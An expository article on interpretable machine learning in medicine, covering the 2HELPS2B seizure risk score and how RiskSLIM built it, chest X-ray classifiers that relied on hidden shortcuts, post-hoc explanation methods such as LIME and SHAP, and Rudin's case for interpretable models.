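Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows isolated spikes and periodic discharges on one side of the brain. Each of these three findings is worth one point, so the score is 3 and the estimated risk is 50%. If the family then explains that the earlier "seizure" was a fainting fit, the doctor can subtract a point, which lowers the estimate to 27%.

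The predicted risks all come from one formula:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\text{score}}}$$

A score of 3 makes the exponent zero, so the predicted risk is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A score of 2 gives 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%, and a score of 0 gives 1/(1 + 20.1), or just under 5%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by *e*, or about 2.7. This fixed pattern does not fit the data perfectly. Of the patients with a score of 2, 34% had seizures, not 27%, and with whole-number points that one prediction cannot be raised on its own.

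The score is quick to use because examining the EEG is the step that takes time, and a shorter list gives doctors less to look for. The easy sum doesn't save time, since a hospital computer could apply a formula with hundreds of terms just as fast. In some scientific simulations, by contrast, the calculation itself takes too long. Doctors can also do the sum wherever they are and tell a colleague the result as a single number.

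### How a computer chose the points

Medicine has used point scores for decades. In many cases a panel of experts simply chose the items and the points, as happened with CHADS₂, a well-known score for stroke risk. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe a method that searches for the best possible score instead. They call it RiskSLIM, for "Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model", and it produced 2HELPS2B. It is a version of the general recipe of loss plus penalty:

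$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+C_0\times(\text{number of features used})$$

Here *sᵢ* is patient *i*'s total, including a constant (−3 in 2HELPS2B), and *yᵢ* is +1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not. The λs are the constant and the points for each feature.

The first term is the logistic loss. For each patient, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If a patient had a seizure, the loss is 0.05 if the model had put the risk at 95%, 0.69 at 50%, and 3.0 at 5%. Because confident mistakes increase the loss so much, a model with a low loss usually has well-calibrated risks.

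The second term adds a fixed penalty, *C*₀, for each feature. Developers can also cap the number of features and make *C*₀ tiny, so that the search finds the best model within the cap.

The λs must also be whole numbers from a short range. For 2HELPS2B, Struck and colleagues allowed values from −10 to 10 and at most six items, chosen from 24 candidate variables. There are more than eight trillion ways to pick six of those variables and give each a nonzero whole number of points, which is too many to try them all.

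Clinicians can add their own requirements, for example that an earlier seizure must not lower the predicted risk. A similar rule would have stopped the pneumonia model from giving asthma a protective score, but only if someone had thought of asthma beforehand.

The search relies on the shape of the loss. If one plots the loss against all possible points, including fractions, it forms a bowl. The method then works like this:

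1. Choose some set of points and calculate the loss and its slope there. Together they define a flat plane, called a cutting plane, that touches the bowl at that spot and never rises above it.
2. Use the planes found so far as a stand-in for the bowl, and find the combination of points with the lowest total of loss and penalty. Allow fractions for now. This step is fast because it does not involve the patients' data.
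3. If the answer contains a fraction, such as 1.4 points for an earlier seizure, split the problem into two branches. In one the item gets at most 1 point, and in the other it gets at least 2.
4. If the answer contains only whole numbers, calculate its true loss on the patients. Keep it if it is the best score so far, and add a new plane that touches the bowl there.
5. Discard any branch where even the planes' lowest total is no better than the best score so far. The planes never rise above the bowl, so that branch cannot contain anything better.
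6. Continue until no branches are left.

An older kind of cutting-plane method has to find the best whole-number answer at every step, and each step takes longer than the last. On an artificial problem with 20 features, it stalled and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's method found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

When the search finishes, it has also proved that no other score within the limits fits the training data better. The proof doesn't guarantee good predictions for new patients, although models this small rarely do much worse on new data than on the training data. It is mainly useful when a score performs badly, because the developers then know that the problem comes from their restrictions and not from the search.

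### Why rounding does worse

A simpler approach is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose the regression gives one finding a weight of 0.9 and three others 0.4 each. A patient with all three of the others has a total of 1.2, which multiplies the odds of a seizure by 3.3. Rounding turns 0.9 into 1 and each 0.4 into 0, so those three findings add nothing to the score.

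Developers often avoid this by scaling the weights up first. If the largest weight becomes 5, the others round to 2 each. The patient's total is now 6, which multiplies the odds by about 400. Patients stay in roughly the right order, so the AUC may look fine, but the predicted risks are much too extreme.

Ustun and Rudin saw both problems when they compared methods on six public datasets. In data on telemarketing calls, plain rounding reduced every weight to zero, so the score gave everyone the same risk. A more careful method, which rounded 1,100 regressions, adjusted the results and kept the best, came close to RiskSLIM on several datasets. They also acknowledge that their automated comparison leaves out the judgement real developers use when they round.

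On the seizure data, Struck and colleagues compared the six-item RiskSLIM score with a regression under the same restrictions. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.819 for RiskSLIM and 0.821 for the regression. But the calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed risks, was 2.7% for RiskSLIM and 8.9% for the regression. Calibration matters because doctors may choose treatments based on the predicted risk. A regression without the restrictions had an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%, but it used 21 variables and fractional weights. Making the score simple enough to add up by hand therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02. These comparisons covered only regression models, and a black box might have done better.

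Later the doctors asked for an even simpler score, with at most four items and several rules about which EEG measurements could appear together. RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801, while the best score from the rounding methods that met all the requirements reached only about 0.75. Without RiskSLIM, the team could easily have concluded that no good four-item score existed. They also considered a five-item version with an AUC of 0.816, but decided the small gain did not justify an item that takes longer to check. Hospital studies of the score have used the original six items.

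### From old recordings to a monitoring rule

The 2017 study used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three US hospitals, and about one in eight patients had a seizure. The researchers repeatedly built the model on four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the rest. However, they used findings from each entire recording, which lasted at least six hours. A doctor deciding after one hour doesn't have all those findings yet, and some of them may appear only after a seizure has begun. In an editorial that The Hospitalist reported on, the neurologists Czeisler and Claassen pointed out that nobody had validated the score on less than six hours of EEG and that it was unclear how much risk was acceptable.

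Three years later, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at five US centres and one in Brussels, in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the researchers' target of 5%. Seizures were again more common than predicted among patients with a score of 2 (34%).

The researchers then calculated the score from the first hour only, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure. The calibration error was 4.2%. To work out how long monitoring should last, they used 1,253 patients from two hospitals that had recorded the exact time of each first seizure. The recommendations were:

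| Score after one hour | Share of patients | Seizure risk over the next 72 hours | Recommended monitoring | Chance of missing a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 21% | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

An earlier recommendation was 48 hours of monitoring for every patient in a coma. The new durations depend on a judgement that missing a seizure in up to 5% of patients is acceptable, and people have to choose that limit because statistics alone can't determine it. A hospital that wanted to miss seizures in fewer than 2% of patients would need 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours instead, so patients with a score of 1 would need more than twice as much monitoring.

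The validation is good evidence that the score works beyond the original hospitals, but it has limitations. Nearly half the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, where Brandon Westover, a neurologist who helped develop the score, directed the EEG monitoring service. The study used past medical records and counted any finding missing from a record as absent. It also included only patients whose doctors had ordered long monitoring, and these patients may differ from others at risk.

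### What happened when hospitals used it

The most widely quoted results come from a Duke University news article, Kingery's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*. It reports that after a year of use at Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Wisconsin, monitoring per patient had fallen by 63.6%, saving $6.1 million. It also says this let the hospitals monitor nearly three times as many patients, which follows from a 63.6% cut with the same equipment (1/0.364 is about 2.7). A large cut is plausible, because the median recording in the 2020 study lasted 48 hours, and the average would have been about 10 hours if every patient had received the minimum recommended time. But the article cites no study for the savings and mentions no comparison group. It also gives no data on deaths to support its headline, and the Swiss trial is a reason to doubt that extra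 monitoring saves many lives.

Valaparla and colleagues published more detail about three hospitals in Texas. From January 2025, specialists there included the score, the seizure risk and the recommended duration of monitoring in their EEG reports. The aim was to cut monitoring by 30% in patients with scores of 0 to 2, and the reported reduction was 22.5%.

| Score | Average before | Average after | Recommended |
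|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Staff still monitored patients much longer than recommended for their scores, especially patients with a score of 0. Valaparla and colleagues note that many of the longest recordings were of cardiac arrest patients, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chances of recovery. Doctors also tended to keep monitoring heavily sedated patients. These are sensible reasons to depart from a rule based only on seizure risk.

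The 22.5% figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December to 21.7 hours in February. December was the higher of the two baseline months, and February was the lowest month afterwards. Averaging all the patients in the table gives a fall from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or about 15%.

This illustrates why before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence. With only two months of baseline data, chance can make a big difference, and the mix of patients and staffing can also change. The Texas specialists also attended a lecture about the project and received regular reminders, which might have shortened monitoring even without the score. Randomly choosing which hospitals introduce the score would give a much clearer answer. Even then, a benefit would not show that interpretability was responsible, because a black-box model that printed "stop after 12 hours" might have worked as well.

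None of the 101 patients in the "after" group had a seizure. The researchers had excluded everyone who had one, but all 18 of those adults had scored above 2, so no low scorer was removed for that reason. The result is reassuring but surprisingly good, because according to the score's own table, about 17 of these 101 patients should have had seizures. Perhaps the Texas patients were less ill, since many were on general wards. Readers may also have given patients higher scores after seeing a seizure, or some seizures may have happened after monitoring stopped. The researchers found no record of later seizures, but without an EEG nobody would have noticed seizures that had no visible signs.

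A team at the University of North Carolina also reduced monitoring in low-risk patients without compromising seizure detection, according to an interview with VJNeurology. Hospitals have widely adopted the score, well ahead of rigorous trials. Westover told Duke Today that he estimated at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care use it.

Researchers have also begun to test whether the score predicts anything besides seizures. In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) studied 33 patients at two hospitals in Ecuador who had not woken properly after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine patients with scores of 2 or more showed no improvement in consciousness, compared with one of the other 24. Five of the nine died, as did five of the 24, but this difference in rates could easily be due to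 chance. The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were to begin with, so its results don't justify using the score to predict recovery.

### Someone has to read the EEG first

Once a specialist has read the EEG, anyone can add up the points, and every later step is easy to check. But five of the six items depend on that reading, which takes training and judgement, and specialists often disagree. If one sees "plus" features and another doesn't, they may estimate the same patient's risk at 50% and 27% respectively.

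Simpler recordings can make up for a shortage of machines, but not for a shortage of experts to read them. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the score to 670 routine EEGs in Taiwan, most of which lasted only 20 to 30 minutes. Within a day, 12% of patients who scored 1 had a seizure, as did all five who scored 4 or more. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a US study of 240 patients with a portable system that non-specialists can set up within five minutes. The score's AUC was 0.85, but an expert still had to interpret the recordings.

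Software can help read the recordings. According to *Rewiring the brain*, a 2026 review, a neural network called SCORE-AI correctly identified 90% of negative recordings in one test, compared with 73% for the consensus of three experts. It identified 87% of the positive recordings, slightly fewer than the experts' 93%.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024) describes a network that shows part of its reasoning. The network sorts 50-second stretches of EEG into seizures, four other harmful patterns and "other". The researchers had 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients, labeled by 124 raters. Pairs of raters agreed on only 52% of samples on average, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

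The network converts an EEG sample into 1,275 numbers. It then measures how similar these are to the numbers for a set of prototypes, which are real EEG samples that at least 20 raters labelled. Each similarity adds to or subtracts from the score for each pattern, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. The screen shows the closest prototypes, so the user can see that the network chose its label because the sample resembles them. Some prototypes lie between two patterns because many real recordings do.

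The network outperformed the black-box model whose weights it started from, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.96 depending on the pattern. At a second hospital, its average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

Eight people, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, then classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. None was an EEG expert. Half had the network's help the first time and half the second. All eight did better with help, averaging 71% correct instead of 47%, and they took an average of 32 seconds per sample instead of 25. The improvement is large, but the study was small and used samples on which experts mostly agreed, so the gain may be different on ordinary recordings.

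The experiment also doesn't show whether the prototypes themselves helped, because users saw them next to a bar chart of the network's predictions, and no group saw the predictions alone. A black box of similar accuracy might have helped users just as much.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the last steps of the network are interpretable. A doctor can see that it treats two recordings as similar but has to guess whether the reason is the height of the waves, the spacing between them or something else. The network also cannot fill in the seizure score by itself. It detects two of the patterns in the "L" item but classifies the brief discharges that earn two points as "other".

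## Chest X-ray models that relied on hidden shortcuts

The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma reflected something true about the patients, but neural networks that classify medical images can also pick up facts about the hospital, such as which scanner took the picture. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut if it predicts well in the training data but has no valid link to the outcome.

Chest X-rays contain many possible shortcuts. Technicians usually place a small metal marker in the image to label the patient's left or right side, and the marker's style varies between hospitals. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which changes the angle and the patient's position. A network trains only on pixels and diagnoses, which don't indicate that it should rely on the lungs rather than the marker.

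### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

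The first figure was misleadingly high. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher-risk than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861, because in most pairs of one positive and one negative case, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH. Within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

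A network that the researchers trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers helped but were not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai images as coming from the emergency department or the wards without error. The emergency department and wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images themselves.

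To test whether pneumonia networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues built several training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
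| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the network scored higher on the usual test and lower on images from Indiana. These scores are good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, and obtaining them required no method for explaining the network. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

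Testing a model at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. As with asthma, the data then reflect the treatment as well as the disease. A network that detects the tube could score well at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

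### COVID-19 detectors that failed elsewhere

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers often took all their positive cases from one source and all their negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

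Their first dataset followed the common approach. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cut from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. One standard remedy, training a network to ignore anything that reveals an image's source, can't work here because the network would also have to ignore the disease.

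The second dataset, which was meant to be better, took all its images from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 in the positive collection and 96,270 in the negative one. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

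Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first kind of network lost about half of its advantage over guessing (from 0.492 to 0.26). The networks trained on the supposedly better data lost about 60% of theirs. The Valencia images came from one region, but the negative ones were from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop. A simpler network and a logistic regression did no better, so the network's complexity did not seem to explain it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because authors may have chosen especially clear cases for their papers, whereas the Valencia hospitals had diagnosed patients with laboratory tests, so some infected patients there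 might have had normal-looking lungs.

These models probably did not harm many patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

### How post-hoc explanations work

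The outside test showed that the networks failed but not what they had relied on, so the researchers used post-hoc explanations to find out. For an image, this is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels or regions that mattered most to the prediction.

The simplest kind uses gradients. If *S* is the network's score for COVID-19 and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the pixel's importance is

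$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel's gradient is how fast the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 3, the gradient is zero even though the pixel accounts for the whole score.

The Integrated Gradients method deals with this by gradually changing a baseline image, such as a black one, into the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so the attribution is 1/3 × 3 = 1. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension, Expected Gradients, that averages over many baselines, in their case X-rays of patients without COVID-19.

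LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches covered up.
3. Get the black box's prediction for every copy.
4. Fit a simple linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
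5. Report the weight of each patch as its attribution.

The linear model only has to imitate the black box near this one image, so it can be much simpler. LIME's inventors tested it on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to classify any animal in snow as a wolf. When the researchers showed people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, more than a third trusted the classifier. Trust fell substantially after people saw explanations that highlighted the snow.

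*LIMEtree* (2020) identifies two weaknesses in LIME. LIME's explanations can change from one run to the next because it chooses the altered copies of an image at random. It also often hides a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour. A patch of snow then becomes an off-white block that still looks like snow, so LIME has not tested what happens when the snow is gone.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order:

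$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[v(\text{features before } i,\text{ and } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of features, and *v* is the model's prediction when given only the features in brackets. Suppose a hypothetical COVID-19 model uses three features: a marker in the style used by the source of the COVID-positive images, shoulders near the top of the image, and cloudy lungs. One patient's X-ray has all three.

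| Features the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Marker | 40% |
| Shoulders | 20% |
| Lungs | 30% |
| Marker and shoulders | 50% |
| Marker and lungs | 70% |
| Shoulders and lungs | 40% |
| All three | 80% |

Three features can come in six orders. In two of them the marker comes first and raises the risk from 10% to 40%, or 30 points. In one it comes after the shoulders only (20% to 50%, 30 points), and in one after the lungs only (30% to 70%, 40 points). In the last two it comes at the end (40% to 80%, 40 points). The marker's attribution is therefore

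$$\frac{30+30+30+40+40+40}{6}=35 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives 25 points for the lungs and 10 for the shoulders. Adding these and the marker's points to the baseline of 10% gives the prediction of 80%. Together, the marker and the lungs raise the risk by 10 points more than their separate effects combined, and SHAP splits those 10 points equally between them.

The number of sets doubles with each feature and passes a billion at 30, so software usually has to estimate the average or use properties of the particular model. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, for example that the attributions add up correctly. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this holds only after someone has decided how to calculate *v*. The model always needs a value for every feature, so the software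 has to fill in the ones the model is supposed not to know. It might take a missing marker style from random patients, or only from patients whose shoulders are in a similar position. The second option matters a great deal in a search for shortcuts, because it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature usually occurs with one it does use.

### What the explanations added

The saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the corners of the image, and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of those places.

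DeGrave and colleagues' second method altered the X-rays using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One network produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers used a version called CycleGAN to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. CycleGAN is trained so that converting an image and then converting it back returns roughly the original, which discourages it from inventing a different patient. The resulting counterfactual images show how the same X-ray might have looked with the opposite diagnosis.

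The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. It also added and removed markers and changed the brightness at the image edges. A GAN of this kind learns how two sets of images differ, but a classifier might not use all of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class.

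Finally, the researchers edited some X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

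These edits are the most convincing evidence about the cause, because they changed one thing and measured the effect. The saliency maps were useful mainly for suggesting what to edit. Averaging all the images from each source could also have suggested edits, since it revealed the different markers and edges. The published edits involve only a few images, so they show that markers can have a huge effect but not how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

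The explanations also suggested a shortcut that the outside test could not detect, because patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Even the AUC of 0.76 may therefore have come partly from this shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

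### When a heat map does not reflect the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. This erases what the network learned about objects, so a map that explained the original network should change completely. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Again, the maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

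Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM calculates importance in one of the network's last layers, where each number summarises a whole region of the image. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A doctor who saw the outline of a lung might take it as a sign that the network had examined the lung.

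The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. The signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomising began. But a person could still make out the shape of a bird in the map after several stages of randomising. DeGrave and colleagues used a closely related method, which is another reason to trust their edited X-rays more than their maps.

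*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the task. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. So failing on one task doesn't rule out a method for other tasks. Passing doesn't prove that a map is correct either, because nobody knows what the correct map is.

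Researchers can also compare the maps with what radiologists see. For the CheXlocalize benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Researchers compared these annotations with heat maps from seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

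Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but on average its hottest point fell inside the right outline 29% less often than the radiologists' point did. For lung lesions, which are often small, the shortfall was 66%. The network detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. When the researchers instead measured how much the outlines overlapped, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two of the ten findings.

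Part of the problem is that Grad-CAM's maps had only 14 × 14 cells for images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels on a side. But a map can also highlight the wrong place because it accurately shows that the network uses a shortcut. The comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations, so a hospital that relied on maps alone might reject a good network or trust a bad one. Such doubts are part of Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead.

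### Newer ways to find and prevent shortcuts

*MedicalPatchNet*, published in 2026, classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and then combines the results, so a map of the patch scores shows what went into the prediction without a separate saliency method. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, its average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. On a longer list of 14 findings, the scores were 0.902 and 0.911. A network of this kind can still learn shortcuts, but if a marker in the corner raised the score for pneumonia, the map would show it. However, a black box still classifies each patch, so a doctor can see that a patch of lung mattered but not why.

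Developers have begun to report how often their heat maps highlight something irrelevant. For *PulmoX-Net*, another X-ray classifier from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from correct predictions. They judged that 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, but in nine they saw signs that the network was using artefacts (things in the image that are not part of the patient's anatomy). This count is more informative than a few chosen examples, and it shows that correct predictions may depend on irrelevant features. However, the clinicians could only judge what Grad-CAM displayed, which is a limitation of any heat map review.

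In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) notes that earlier methods of altering scans often covered part of the scan with preset values or pasted in a piece of another, which produced images that no real patient could have. Murtaza's method uses a GAN to generate a counterfactual image, a believable version of the scan with the opposite diagnosis, and then measures the difference between the two. Murtaza tested it on artificial images, tuberculosis X-rays and brain tumour scans. The method is meant to show where the disease is. Using it to find shortcuts would also require giving the altered images to the classifier, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

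Better training data can prevent some shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek said that changing the data had made a large difference in their experiments, while changing the network's design had made little. More detailed labels can also help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that a network did significantly better at other hospitals when its training images also showed where the disease was. Marking the location takes radiologists much more time than answering yes or no for each image. Adding more images was not a good substitute, and it made a standard network considerably worse at four of nine diseases on the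 original hospital's images.

Using data from only one institution removes differences between hospitals, but it does not guarantee stable results. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays from a single institution and got an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, collected over a partly overlapping period. A hospital therefore needs to keep testing a network on its own recent patients, even if the network was developed there.

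## What interpretability costs in accuracy, measured on kidney offers and hospital falls

Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes after the fact applies to any method of explanation, not only to unreliable heat maps. Suppose a hospital uses a black box and gives its doctors a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matches only 90% of the black box's predictions, it gives a false account of the other 10%. If it matches all of them, the hospital can use it and drop the black box. Rudin adds that developers could often have built an equally accurate interpretable model in the first place.

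### Explanations that are not replacements

An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the secret formula used in courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that uses only age and criminal history.

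*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures how much of a black box's behavior SHAP and LIME explanations capture. The researchers turned each method's attributions into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the sum with the black box's predictions for new cases. R² averaged 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME across 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box, so the SHAP curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the predictions. This shortfall applies to SHAP's summary curves and not to its explanations of single patients, which always add up to the prediction.

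Rudin's dilemma is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. A bank can tell a rejected applicant that the black box would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less, and can check this by running the model again. The statement is exactly true, even though it couldn't replace the model. Rudin replies that several changes might have led to approval, and that the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. The statement also doesn't help a user who needs to account for something the model leaves out. These are good reasons to want more than this kind of explanation, but they don't make it false.

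The argument for interpretable models depends heavily on the claim that an equally accurate one often exists. Where none does, a hospital has to choose between a model it can't interpret and one that makes more mistakes.

### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest for:

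- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS scores each list by its loss plus a penalty, and in under a minute it proved that no other list of rules did better on that measure. The list's true and false positive rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130-odd inputs.

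This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so it is a poor stand-in for complex models fitted to data. A better test was FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data, and one won a prize.

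Researchers still disagree about whether interpretable models are generally less accurate. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that expects simpler models to lose accuracy and another that accepts the trade-off in theory but says it seldom appears in practice, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

### Why there may be a simple model among the good ones

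Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains all models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here *F* is the collection of models under consideration, L̂ is the average error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error people are willing to accept. If the best model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 210 wrong. These models can use different features and make mistakes on different people.

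*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why a large Rashomon set tends to include a simple model. It treats models as points in space, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also be in the set, and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model.

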